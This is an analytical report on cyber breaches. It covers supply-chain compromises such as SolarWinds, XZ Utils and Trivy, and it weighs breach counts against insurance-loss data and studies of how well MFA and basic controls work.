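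The security company FireEye, one of the victims, discovered the backdoor after its staff noticed during a routine check that an employee's account had a second phone registered for MFA. They asked the employee, who had not registered it. Investigators found that intruders had stolen the tools FireEye used to test its clients' defences, and they traced the earliest signs of the intrusion to an Orion server. They then examined some 50,000 lines of Orion's code and found the backdoor. FireEye announced the discovery on 13 December, more than eight months after the first tampered update. According to later press reports, the US Justice Department had noticed suspicious traffic from one of its own Orion servers in May, but nobody had found the cause.

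The build implant was among the most exotic attacks in the public record, but the same attackers also used much simpler methods. CISA said that about 30% of the wider campaign's victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds, and that the attackers got into some of them by guessing passwords. SolarWinds never established how the attackers first entered its own network, but it thought the most likely explanations were password guessing, phishing and a zero-day in another company's software.

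### XZ Utils, 2024

XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that comes with nearly every version of Linux. One volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it for years. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful fixes. The next year, other accounts with little or no history complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to let somebody else take over. He replied that it was an unpaid hobby and that he had long-term mental health problems. By early 2023 Jia Tan could approve changes and publish releases. Many security researchers suspect that the complaining accounts were part of the same operation, but nobody has publicly identified the people behind any of them.

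In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version of XZ with a backdoor. Most of the malicious code was inside files that looked like test samples for the compression tools. The instructions for assembling it were only in the package that Linux distributors download, not in the public source code, where other programmers were more likely to look. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins loads XZ's library. The backdoor interfered with the login check on those systems, so anyone with a particular secret key could run commands without an account.

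Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by chance while measuring small changes in a database's speed on a test version of Debian, a widely used form of Linux. He noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking 0.8 seconds instead of about 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March, five weeks after the release. The backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run, and there are no known victims.

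The code was exotic, as was the more than two years of patient work to get it accepted. But Jia Tan got access by persuading an overworked maintainer to grant it, without needing a stolen password or software flaw.

### Salesloft Drift and F5, 2025

In two cases from 2025, attackers used suppliers in different ways. The first involved Drift, a chat tool owned by the software company Salesloft. Many companies had connected Drift to their customer records at Salesforce. Each connection relied on an OAuth token, a standing permission that lets one program use another without a password or second factor.

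Intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where developers store code, between March and June 2025. They later got into Drift's cloud systems and stole its customers' tokens. From 8 to 18 August they used the tokens to copy Salesforce data, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys that people had pasted into support requests. Google estimated that the thefts might have affected more than 700 organisations. MFA on the customers' own accounts could not stop the intruders, because using a token doesn't require a new login.

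The Drift thefts were unusual in scale, but nothing in the published account of them required secret knowledge. Salesloft has not explained how the intruders got into its GitHub account, so that step could have been more sophisticated than the rest.

In October 2025, F5 announced that a state-backed group had been in its systems for a long time and had copied some of the source code for its BIG-IP products, along with information about flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed. BIG-IP is a family of edge devices that direct and protect traffic for many large organisations. The stolen information could save an attacker much of the work of finding zero-days to use in later intrusions.

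F5 said it knew of no critical flaws among them, and outside reviewers found no sign that the intruders had altered its software. F5 released patches for dozens of flaws on the same day. For customers who installed them, the patches removed much of the value of what the group had stolen. According to press reports, the intruders had got in through F5's own software, which staff had left vulnerable and exposed to the internet.

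### TeamPCP, 2026

The largest theft of 2026 involving tampered software was probably that of about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. Tom's Hardware's *$6 billion Binance heist began with fake job interviews* reports that one engineer downloaded a tampered installer after a web search and that a fake recruiter tricked another into installing malware. These methods are closer to phishing and pretexting than to an attack through a trusted supplier's updates. The most consequential supply-chain compromise was the campaign by the extortion group TeamPCP. Krebs (2026), in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia*, calls it the longest-running series of software supply-chain attacks ever.

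TeamPCP put malicious code into tools that programmers use. When programmers ran these tools, the code stole their credentials, which the group used to tamper with the programmers' own projects. A program called Shai-Hulud automated part of the cycle.

The best-documented stage involved Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Many organisations run it automatically every time they build a program, on machines that also hold passwords and cloud keys. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) says that in late February attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated workflows on GitHub and stole a privileged token. Aqua replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, and on 19 March the attackers used those to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

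The attackers also changed 76 of the 77 version labels on a related component, so that users who asked for an old, trusted version received new malicious code. To make the change harder to notice, they copied the original authors' names, dates and descriptions. The malicious code stole credentials before running the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected.

Forging the history took some skill, but the weakness that let the attackers in was avoidable. Boost Security's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) says that Boost's own scanning tool had identified the workflow's weakness months earlier. Boost has a commercial reason to point this out, but Aqua itself also blames a misconfiguration and incomplete replacement of credentials.

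The European Commission received the malicious version of Trivy through its normal updates. CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reports that the attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts on the day of the release. The Commission's security staff received the first alerts five days later and shut off their access the next day. By then the attackers had taken about 92 gigabytes of compressed data relating to the websites of up to 71 departments and other EU bodies. A different extortion group, ShinyHunters, published the data on 28 March.

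Australian police put the whole campaign at more than 1,000 organisations and 500,000 stolen credentials, according to iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group*. The security firm CloudSEK linked more than 2,500 organisations to just one stage, the tampering with LiteLLM, a program that connects users to AI models. Qualysec's *Trivy Breach Cascades Into LiteLLM, Potentially Exposing Thousands of Organizations* (2026) says these organisations appeared in the captured data but were not all confirmed victims.

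Police charged two alleged members, aged 21 and 23, in August. Before then, somebody had published Shai-Hulud's source code, and TeamPCP had offered $1,000 for the largest supply-chain attack using it. Planting a backdoor in trusted software takes much less skill when the attacker has a developer's stolen password and a ready-made program. Malik (2026), of the security company Rubrik, counted more than 400 software supply-chain incidents between January and late July 2026. One campaign can produce many incidents, so this is not a count of independent attackers, but intelligence services are clearly no longer the only ones using the technique.

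### What Verizon's 48% includes

Verizon's 2026 report found that third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. That figure combines three kinds of relationship with a vendor, so it covers much more than attacks like SolarWinds.

Verizon's third-party breaches include those that involve a vendor's software. This category covers backdoors such as the one in Orion, but also breaches in which an attacker exploited an ordinary flaw in a vendor's product. A company breached through a firewall it had left unpatched for a year would therefore count as having a third-party breach. When the 2025 edition came out, Alex Pinto, who leads the study, explained that "your choice of vendor influences if you are vulnerable or not" (ASIS International, 2025).

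This category alone could account for much of the 48% total. Attackers got in by exploiting a flaw in about 28% of all breaches, and Verizon says most of those breaches belong in this category. They would therefore make up between 14 and 28 of the 48 percentage points. The growth of exploitation probably also explains part of the rise from 30% to 48%.

A vendor may also be involved because it stores the victim's data. Attackers may break into the vendor, but Verizon also includes cases where they log in to the customer's account with a stolen password, as the Snowflake thieves did. Finally, a vendor may have credentials for the victim's systems or a connection into its network. Verizon's example is the breach of the American retailer Target more than a decade ago, which began at a supplier. Some breaches involve more than one of these relationships. In the Drift case, the attackers stole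 tokens from one vendor and used them to take data stored with another.

Verizon traces many of the widely reported cloud cases of 2025 to missing MFA, credentials that nobody had replaced, or accounts with more access than they needed. Vendors are slow to fix such problems. In data on their cloud systems, only 23% of organisations had fully corrected missing or faulty MFA, and it took almost eight months to resolve half of the findings about weak passwords and excessive permissions.

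Verizon doesn't publish the share of breaches in which someone planted code in a trusted product. Mandiant's narrower category of compromised third parties accounted for 5% of its cases in 2025, but that too includes simple credential theft. A 2021 Cyentia Institute study of 50 of the largest incidents to affect several organisations found that attacks on credentials also played a part in 25 of them. The median incident affected 31 organisations besides the one at its centre, and software supply-chain compromises affected the most.

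### What customers can do and what only suppliers can do

Customers had little chance of recognising the tampered software before installing it. Checking digital signatures might have exposed the altered Trivy component, because the attackers' changes lacked the original signatures, but it would not have helped with Orion.

Waiting before installing updates would have helped in some cases. The malicious Trivy program was available for just over three hours on 19 March, so a one-day delay would have avoided it. The XZ backdoor lasted five weeks, less time than stable Linux systems usually take to adopt a new version. Orion customers would have had to wait more than eight months. Delay also leaves known flaws open, which let more attacks through in Di Tizio and colleagues' model. An organisation can delay routine releases by a few days and install security fixes at once, but an attacker can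 describe a malicious update as a security fix.

Customers have more control over what trusted software can do once it is installed. CISA told a US senator in 2021 that a firewall blocking outgoing connections from Orion servers would have neutralised the backdoor. It knew of victims with this setup whom the attackers had not exploited further, but said the measure was not practical for every organisation. The login company Okta escaped the Drift thefts because its Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved IP addresses. Separating networks and keeping backups offline would have limited NotPetya's damage even where the tampered update was installed.

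Trivy's users could also have specified an exact, unchangeable version of the component instead of a movable label, which protected most of those who did. Versions from before April 2025 were an exception, according to an advisory published by GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, because they fetched a second component by its label and could still bring in malicious code. CERT-EU recommends giving automated build systems only the cloud permissions they need, so that a stolen key gives an attacker less access. Cisco Talos (2026) advises organisations to keep an inventory of the libraries they use, which doesn't block an attack but helps them find out quickly whether they have the affected software.

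Other defences work only at the supplier. No customer could protect SolarWinds' build server, replace the credentials Aqua had missed or secure the tokens that Drift stored. Suppliers can build the same source code on two separate systems and compare the results. This would probably have exposed the file that SUNSPOT swapped if the attackers controlled only one of the systems. The same check would have failed for XZ if both systems had started from the tampered package, since both would have produced the same backdoor. To catch it, someone would have had to compare the package with the public source code.

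A large customer can write such requirements into a contract with a company like SolarWinds. It has no contract with a volunteer like Collin, so companies that depend on his software would have to pay for the extra checking or do it themselves.

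## Counting breaches and weighing them by loss

Counting breaches gives the NotPetya attack that wrecked Maersk's network the same weight as a break-in that costs a small firm a few thousand dollars. Weighing them by loss changes the ranking. In the best-known studies of very large losses, state-backed attackers account for a much larger share of the damage than of the incidents. The case for ranking exotic techniques higher is weaker because it depends heavily on NotPetya.

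### Why the two rankings differ

A kind of breach can be rare and still account for most of the loss, or common and account for little of it:

share of loss = share of breaches × (mean loss for this kind of breach ÷ mean loss for all breaches)

If 5% of breaches begin with a zero-day, and those breaches cost three times the average, zero-days account for 15% of the loss.

Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reports that large clients of the insurer Chubb made about 15 claims per 100 cyber policies in 2024 and about 10 in 2025, while their average claim in the US doubled from about $2.2 million to $4.4 million. That comes to roughly $33 million per 100 policies in 2024 and $44 million in 2025, so the number of claims fell by a third while the loss rose by a third.

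Cyber losses are also heavy-tailed, meaning a few events account for a large part of the total. Suppose 100 breaches occur, 95 of them mundane and five exotic. Ninety-nine cost $100,000 each and one costs $90.1 million, for a total of $100 million. Exotic attacks account for 90.5% of the loss if the expensive breach is exotic, but 0.5% if it is mundane. The count and the median are the same in both cases, so you can't use either to determine which kind of attack does more damage.

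Real losses are nearly as lopsided. In the Cyentia Institute's data for 2015 to 2024, the median loss was $603,000 and the mean was $14 million, 23 times as high. Five percent of incidents cost more than $32 million each. Cyentia's *IRIS 20/20 Xtreme* (2020) reported that losses fit a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the losses form a bell curve. The mean of such a distribution is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms. The newer median and 95th percentile imply a σ of about 2.4 and a mean of about $11 million, fairly close to the recorded $14 million. On the same assumptions, the costliest 5% of incidents would account for nearly 80% of all losses. The newer data don't fit the curve perfectly, because they include a growing number of low-cost accidental disclosures, but a small minority of incidents clearly accounts for most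 of the total.

A study that leaves out this minority will find that all methods cost about the same. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) put the average breach at $4.91 million when it began with a supplier and $4.8 million when it began with phishing. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), voice and text-message phishing was among the costliest methods at $5.29 million, against an overall average of $4.99 million. Weighting breaches by loss would raise this method's share of the total only from 17% to 18%. But the 602 organisations IBM studied all had breaches of between 2,590 and 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026). Equifax's breach was more than a thousand times the upper end of that range.

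### What American insurance claims show

Verizon's annual breach reports contain little about cost, so the same team used insurance records to produce a separate study, the *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026). It covers 69,683 US cyber insurance claims for incidents between January 2019 and October 2025. The claims came from CyberAcuView, an organisation that insurers founded to pool such data. Insurers had recorded losses for 38,181 of the claims. Verizon approximated the full cost of each incident by adding the policyholder's deductible to what the insurer had paid or set aside.

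Half of these claims involved losses above $83,000, a tenth above $920,000 and 2.5% above $5 million. Verizon withheld the mean to keep language models from picking it up and spreading it, but disclosed that it was in seven figures, which makes it at least 12 times the median. The costliest 2.5% of claims must account for at least a fifth of the total loss, because all the other claims would contribute only about $785,000 to the mean even if each had cost as much as these percentiles allow. The true share is probably much higher.

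Software supply-chain incidents make up only 2% of the claims, but their median loss is $252,666, three times the overall median, and the costliest 2.5% exceed $100 million. The category includes outages caused by faulty software as well as attacks such as the one on SolarWinds, so these figures are weaker evidence of the danger from attacks than they appear. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers with no attacker involved. Verizon's chart for this category covers 600 claims, so the top 2.5% is about 15 claims, and a single bad update could have produced most of them.

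We also can't calculate the share of total loss that comes from supply-chain incidents. If 2.5% of supply-chain claims exceed $100 million, the mean supply-chain claim must be at least $2.5 million. These incidents would then account for at least 5% of total loss if the overall mean is $1 million, or at least 2.5% if it is $2 million. The true share could be far higher, and some unknown part of it comes from incidents that weren't attacks.

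Other insurers' figures have the same problem. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025) attributes 28% of the value of its large cyber claims in 2024 to outages and to incidents such as companies wrongfully collecting or processing data. Either can happen without an intruder entering a company's network.

Verizon has a separate category for third-party incidents, in which somebody compromises a hosting or service provider and its customers suffer too. The median loss in this category is about $141,000, and the costliest 2.5% exceed $12 million. Business interruption accounts for half of the known losses in the supply-chain and third-party categories combined. Across all closed claims with a known type of loss, it appears in only about 10% but accounts for 22% of the money.

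The clearest comparison of count and cost concerns ransomware and business email compromise. In the latter, a fraudster typically impersonates a supplier, often by continuing a stolen email conversation, and persuades the victim to pay an invoice into the wrong bank account. The HIPAA Journal's *Verizon Releases Inaugural Breach Impact Study* (2026) gives the figures for healthcare:

| Incident type in healthcare | Share of claims | Share of cost | Median cost |
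|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 39% | 60% | $77,051 |
| Business email compromise | 22% | 10% | $94,924 |

The typical email fraud costs more than the typical ransomware attack, but the average ransomware attack costs over three times as much as the average email fraud (60 ÷ 39, divided by 10 ÷ 22). A fraudster can steal only what the diverted invoices are worth, while ransomware occasionally shuts down a whole hospital. In public administration, ransomware accounts for 64% of claims and 79% of cost.

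None of this separates mundane attacks from exotic ones. Attackers deploy ransomware after getting in, whether they entered with a stolen password or a zero-day. Verizon comes closest to a comparison in a remark about 2023, when the costliest claims became much more expensive. It notes that attackers used many zero-days in ransomware campaigns that year and suggests a possible connection. But the number of claims on excess policies, which add cover on top of another policy, also more than doubled. Large zero-day campaigns could have caused that increase by producing bigger losses, or the data may have included more of these policies.

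Weighting by dollars also gives more influence to large companies. The median loss was about $283,000 for companies with more than $250 million in revenue and $38,000 for those with less than $25 million. Relative to revenue, the smaller companies lost more. The costliest 2.5% of their claims exceeded 7% of annual revenue, while the same threshold for larger companies was below 2%. A small manufacturer that wants to avoid bankruptcy would therefore learn little from a ranking by total dollars.

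### State attackers and stolen logins in the largest incidents

Cyentia's studies of extreme incidents identify the attackers and some of their techniques. Its Xtreme study covers 103 events from 2015 to 2019, each involving at least $20 million in losses or 20 million records. It found usable loss estimates for 74 of them, totalling $18 billion. State-affiliated groups were responsible for 20 events, about a fifth, but 43% of the losses. The median loss was $114 million for their attacks and $30 million for attacks by organised criminals.

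NotPetya accounts for $3.5 billion of the total, spread over nine victims that Cyentia counted as separate events. Without those nine events, state-affiliated groups are behind 11 of the remaining 94 (12%) and about 30% of the losses. Their share of losses is still larger than their share of events, but much smaller than when NotPetya is included.

The same study found credential attacks in 46 events with losses of about $10 billion, more than for any other technique. Attackers exploited known flaws in 22 events that cost more than $8 billion. Cyentia's suggestion that faster patching might have avoided half of all the costs is too optimistic, because NotPetya makes up a large part of this sum and could use copied logins to spread to patched computers.

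Cyentia Institute's *IRIS Tsunami* (2021), the study of 50 large incidents that each affected several organisations, attributes an even larger share to states, which were behind ten of the incidents and 58% of the recorded losses. Credential attacks featured in 25 incidents that accounted for 68% of the losses, and software supply-chain compromises featured in eight that accounted for 42%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the groups overlap.

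Here NotPetya counts as one incident costing $7.3 billion, because Cyentia included losses across its many victims. It belongs to all three groups. Equifax's breach cost $1.7 billion and belongs to the first two, since the losses Cyentia attributes to criminals come to less than that. Another $5.1 billion comes from Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which an app developer passed users' data to a political consultancy. Most of that sum was a fine, and it belongs to none of the three groups. Recalculating the shares from Cyentia's rounded totals shows how much depends on these incidents:

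| Incidents left out | Credential attacks' share of loss | State-affiliated attackers' share of loss | Supply-chain compromises' share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 58% | 42% |
| NotPetya | 45% | 28% | 1% |
| NotPetya and Equifax | 34% | 14% | 1% |
| NotPetya, Equifax and Facebook | 84% | 35% | about 3% |

Credential attacks account for the largest share in every row. State-affiliated attackers account for 17% to 20% of incidents in every row, and for a larger share of losses than of incidents in three of the four. Supply-chain compromises account for a larger share of losses than of incidents only when NotPetya is included. A single incident can move these percentages so far that none of them is a stable estimate. But they are better evidence for giving more weight to state attackers than for giving more weight to exotic techniques.

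NotPetya and Equifax make up about $9 billion of the $10.2 billion in losses that Cyentia attributes to states. The Equifax attackers exploited a known flaw, and only NotPetya's delivery was exotic. These losses therefore give little support to the common assumption that states cause damage by exotic means. A company could take state attackers seriously and still conclude that it should start with patches and administrators' accounts.

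Cyentia's summary presents the 68% as a figure for initial access, but it covers every stage of an intrusion, as does Verizon's 39% for credential abuse. It therefore doesn't mean that better login controls would have prevented 68% of the losses. Neither study has a category for zero-days, so the cost of zero-days can't be compared directly with that of known flaws.

Both studies also predate some very expensive criminal attacks. UnitedHealth put the cost of the Change Healthcare attack, which began with a stolen login, at about $3.1 billion for 2024, nearly as much as all the NotPetya losses in the Xtreme study. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that a ransomware attack in 2025 stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover and caused a loss of £1.9 billion, making it the most economically damaging cyber incident in British history. An updated study might well find that criminals account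 for a larger share of extreme losses than before 2021.

The size of a loss depends on more than the technique. In the Xtreme study, the median loss was $109 million where the victim had visibly mishandled its response and $39 million where Cyentia saw no such signs. Some of that gap may exist because a bigger disaster is harder to handle well and attracts more scrutiny. Still, the same stolen password can lead to very different losses depending on how quickly the victim contains the intruder and restores its systems.

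### Harms without a price

Even a complete set of insurance claims would omit much of the damage. Policies have limits, and an insurer may record only the limit when the actual loss was higher. Verizon found that about 0.7% of claims had reached the policy limit and judged that this had little effect on its analysis. The median would barely change, but the total could be far too low. If actual losses in those claims averaged $50 million more than recorded, the mean for all claims would rise by $350,000. Verizon notes that supply-chain incidents are the most likely to exhaust a policy, so the recorded figures probably understate their share of total losses.

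PropertyCasualty360 (2026) reports that groups such as Interlock search stolen files for the victim's insurance policies so that they can demand as much as possible while staying below the coverage limit.

Many losses never become claims, because some organisations have no cyber insurance and others suffer losses smaller than their deductible. According to press reports, Jaguar Land Rover had not finalised a cyber policy before it was attacked. If so, even Britain's costliest incident would be missing from insurers' data. Insurers also exclude some attacks by states. Several refused to pay for NotPetya, calling it an act of war, which led to years of litigation. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required cyber policies sold in its market to exclude certain state-backed attacks. Claims may therefore understate the damage from state-backed attackers, who stand out in Cyentia's data.

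Public records have different gaps. Journalists seldom write about losses as small as $83,000. Cyentia found reported losses for only 30 of the 50 incidents in its Tsunami study, and most incidents in its wider database have none. Among 2024 incidents with a known loss, the median was $950,000 in the records Cyentia normally uses but $28.5 million in Feedly's.

Espionage is the largest omission from loss data for anyone comparing mundane and exotic attacks. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) describes criminals as the biggest threat by volume and reports that states are expanding their espionage. A ransomware victim can count lost sales and recovery costs, but it is much harder to say what the State Department lost when Storm-0558 copied 60,000 of its emails. Cyentia had some breakdown of costs for 49 extreme events, and none of them had a recorded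 amount for lost competitive advantage. A rival that uses stolen designs may take years to win customers from the victim, who may never connect their loss to the theft.

Much of the harm also falls on people and organisations other than the one the attacker entered. *IRIS Tsunami*, a Cyentia Institute blog post about the study, reports that central victims bear nearly two-thirds of the losses in incidents that affect several organisations, so the others bear more than a third. These figures cover only recorded losses. The drivers who queued for petrol during the Colonial shutdown and the patients whose prescriptions were delayed by the Change Healthcare attack mostly had no claim to file. An insurer might eventually pay for some of this harm through lawsuits against its client, but liability losses appear in only 6.4% of Verizon's claims, and cases can take years to settle. These harms can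 be just as large after a mundane attack, so including them wouldn't necessarily raise the share of losses from exotic attacks.

Past losses are an especially poor guide to attacks that have not yet done their main damage. Volt Typhoon's access to American infrastructure may so far have cost its victims little beyond the expense of removing it. If such access created a 1% chance each year of a $100 billion disruption, the expected loss would be $1 billion a year, but in most decades the recorded loss from disruption would be zero.

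## Whether basic controls prevent most compromises

Breach counts and loss totals don't show which controls would have prevented the breaches. Comparisons of accounts or organisations with and without a particular control are better evidence, and they show that MFA stops nearly all automated and bulk attacks on individual accounts. For whole organisations, most studies also find that basic controls help, but the measured effects are smaller and hard to separate from the effects of everything else that careful companies do.

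### MFA on individual accounts

Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, studied login challenges, the extra proof of identity that Google demands when a login looks suspicious. These include entering a code from a text message, approving a prompt on a phone or answering a question. The researchers used Google's existing records of attacks to identify hijackers' logins between February and May 2018. Their sample contained 300,000 challenges to bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to attackers targeting a particular person.

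Text-message codes stopped every bot in the sample, 96% of phishing attacks, and 76% of targeted attacks. Phone prompts stopped 99% of phishing attacks and 90% of targeted attacks. Asking where the user had last logged in stopped only 10% of phishing attacks, probably because phishers collect that information along with the password. Security keys, small devices that work only with the genuine website, stopped every attack they faced, but only two of those attacks were targeted.

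These rates are for single challenges, and a determined attacker can try again. The 453 targeted challenges involved 214 accounts, about two each. If each attempt to get past a text-message code had an independent 24% chance of success, an attacker who tried twice would succeed 42% of the time. The sample also includes only attackers Google identified, so it may lack the most capable ones.

Google has a reason not to require a second proof of identity at every login. In one experiment, 38% of users did not have access to their phone when challenged (Google, 2019).

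A study of business accounts at Microsoft produced an even higher figure. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, estimated that MFA reduces the risk of compromise by 99.2%. Between April and September 2022, specialists reviewed accounts with suspicious activity and confirmed 1,525 compromised accounts with MFA and 15,195 without. Users often don't report a compromise, so the researchers used random samples to estimate what share the reviews had caught, and scaled up the counts. This gave compromise rates of 0.0079% with MFA and 1.0071% without:

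1 − (0.0079% ÷ 1.0071%) = 99.2%

Much of this result depends on how the researchers scaled their counts. They in effect multiplied the count for accounts with MFA by about 39 and the count for accounts without it by about 466. The published rates imply that the two groups were similar in size, so if the reviews had caught the same share of compromises in each, the reduction would have been about 91%. Organisations that turn on MFA may also protect their accounts in other ways. All the researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the login service they studied.

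The test on leaked passwords is more convincing. Among 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked, attackers had tried the password on 7,861 that had MFA. MFA stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Most would presumably have succeeded without it, since the attackers had the right password. Text-message codes failed in 1.7% of cases and Microsoft's phone app in about 1%. These results are close to Google's for phishing, and they suggest that MFA would have stopped most of the logins behind the Snowflake thefts.

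### From accounts to whole companies

An intruder may need only one account to enter a company. Suppose attackers have the passwords of 100 employees, and MFA independently stops each attempt 98.6% of the time. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76%. Entry is even easier through an account that the company forgot to cover with MFA, like Colonial's old VPN profile.

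*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, published in 2023 by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compares companies' answers to a security questionnaire with their cyber claims and reported incidents from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, Marsh McLennan divided the incident rate among companies without it by the rate among companies with it, so a ratio of 2 means that companies without the control had incidents twice as often.

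MFA did surprisingly badly. Requiring it for all remote logins, administrators and sensitive data had a ratio of only 1.44, or about 31% fewer incidents. MFA for administrators alone had a ratio of 0.85, so companies with it had more incidents than companies without it.

MFA is very unlikely to cause break-ins, so the 0.85 must have another explanation. It could be chance, which can't be ruled out because Marsh McLennan gives neither the number of companies nor margins of error. It may also reflect confounding, if companies with and without a control differ in some other way that affects their risk. Banks, for example, tend to have good controls but also attract more attackers.

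Confounding can also make a control look better than it is. Suppose half of all companies are careful and have a 5% incident rate, while the other half are careless and have a 15% rate. Suppose also that MFA has no effect, but 80% of the careful companies use it and only 20% of the careless ones do. Companies with MFA would then have an incident rate of 7%, and companies without it 13%. MFA would get a ratio of 1.86, which is higher than its actual score.

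Marsh McLennan's results show signs of this problem. Companies that aimed to patch high-severity flaws within seven days had a ratio of 2.19, but companies with the same target for critical flaws, which are more dangerous, had a ratio of only 1.57. This is probably because only very well-run companies try to patch the less urgent flaws so quickly. Woods and Seymour's *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, gives another example. Ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom in 69% of cases, compared with 81% for victims without it, even though MFA does not help restore files.

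The companies also fill out the questionnaires themselves, and those that lack these controls may have trouble getting insurance. The patching question is about a target, so a company could truthfully answer yes and still patch late.

A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that wider use of a control would prevent many incidents. If a share *a* of companies already has the control, its ratio is *r*, and the control itself causes the whole difference, then universal adoption would reduce incidents by:

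1 − 1 ÷ (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *r*)

| Control | Ratio | Companies that had it | Reduction if all had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically enforced secure settings | 5.58 | 96% | 15% |
| Central control of administrator rights on computers | 2.92 | 35% | 56% |
| Advanced security software on computers | 2.23 | 82% | 18% |
| Seven-day target for high-severity patches | 2.19 | 24% | 47% |

Enforced settings have by far the highest ratio, but few companies lacked them. Given the overall incident rate of 9.6%, those few must have had a rate of about 45%, which suggests they had other problems too. The reductions in the last column are therefore high estimates, and they overlap, so we can't add them together.

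Marsh McLennan repeated the exercise in 2025. By then nearly every company had MFA, and those that used phishing-resistant forms of it on all accounts had better results, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025). TechIntelPro puts the advantage of phishing-resistant over standard MFA at 9%. Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to have a serious incident, according to *Cyber incident response planning a key control in reducing cyber risk* (Musselwhite, 2025). Rehearsing might help companies stop an intrusion before it becomes serious, but careful companies are also more likely to rehearse.

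### What other studies of organisations found

Woods and Seymour's review compares 128 variables across 18 studies. Reducing the attack surface (the systems and services an outsider can reach) was consistently the most effective measure, followed by fast patching. The insurer Coalition, for example, found that customers running software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to make a claim. Woods and Seymour conclude that how well a company implements a control matters more than whether it has the control.

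None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial. Many of the researchers measured what they could scan from the internet, so there is more evidence about exposed servers than about controls inside the network. But a causal effect from the two leading measures is more believable than it would be from the correlations alone, because an attacker can't exploit a service that is switched off or a flaw that the owner has fixed.

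Surveys give less consistent results. Woods and Seymour cite a study in which Israeli firms with six easy controls, including two-factor logins and up-to-date software, reported attacks less often (42% against 80%). But *Digital Adoption and Cyber Security* (2025), a study of Canadian businesses, found no significant link between any single protective technology and the chance of an incident. Company size and industry were better predictors. Companies with better monitoring may notice more incidents, which would hide some of the benefit of their controls.

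Each control also covers only some routes of attack. Team Cymru's *Coalition's Daniel Woods on What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Security Controls* reports that half of the ransomware incidents among Coalition's customers began at a VPN or firewall, but 40% to 60% of those involved stolen credentials rather than a software flaw. Patching these devices could therefore have blocked entry in only 20% to 30% of the ransomware incidents, and stronger logins in a similar share. Neither measure does much to stop an employee from paying a false invoice. Email compromise and payment fraud make up 58% of Coalition's claims, according to BGI's *Cyber Claims Insight 2026* (2026).

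### Cyber Essentials

The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme has certified organisations since 2014. It requires five basic controls: firewalls, secure configuration, restricted user access, malware protection and security updates. Organisations assess themselves for the basic certificate, while independent assessors test their systems for the higher one, Cyber Essentials Plus.

In a speech published by the UK government in October 2024, the cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim and that this proved the scheme worked. The comparison can't prove that, because certified organisations differ from others in more than certification. Fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*, and those that seek one are probably more careful to begin with.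 Some certified organisations also get insurance at no extra cost, while uncertified organisations have to buy it and may do so because they expect to need it.

On the same day, the government published Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held one. The evaluation relied largely on opinions rather than measuring the effect on successful attacks, because attacks may be infrequent and organisations may not disclose them. Of the certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But organisations without a certificate were similarly confident in their own security, which Pye Tait Consulting attributed to overconfidence.

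The evaluation also cites an earlier finding that the controls mitigate 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit over the internet. Woods and Seymour describe a study with a similar result. The researchers invented four company networks and randomly chose 200 real vulnerabilities, of which 137 could have affected the networks. The controls fully or partly mitigated 98.5% of those 137. They would almost certainly stop a smaller share of real attacks, because the researchers assumed that the companies installed patches on time and real attackers don't choose vulnerabilities at random.

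A British wealth management company asked its whole network of more than 2,800 partner firms to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus and then saw about 80% fewer incidents, according to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). This comes closer to a fair test because the result depends less on which firms would have volunteered. But there was no similar group of firms for comparison, so incidents might have fallen anyway, for example after an unusually bad year.

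### The Community Defense Model

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, publishes a list of recommended controls and a model for scoring them. Its analysts describe each of five common attack types as a set of techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue, then identify which controls defend against each technique. CIS reports that its cheapest and easiest group of controls defends against 77% of these techniques, and its full list against 91%.

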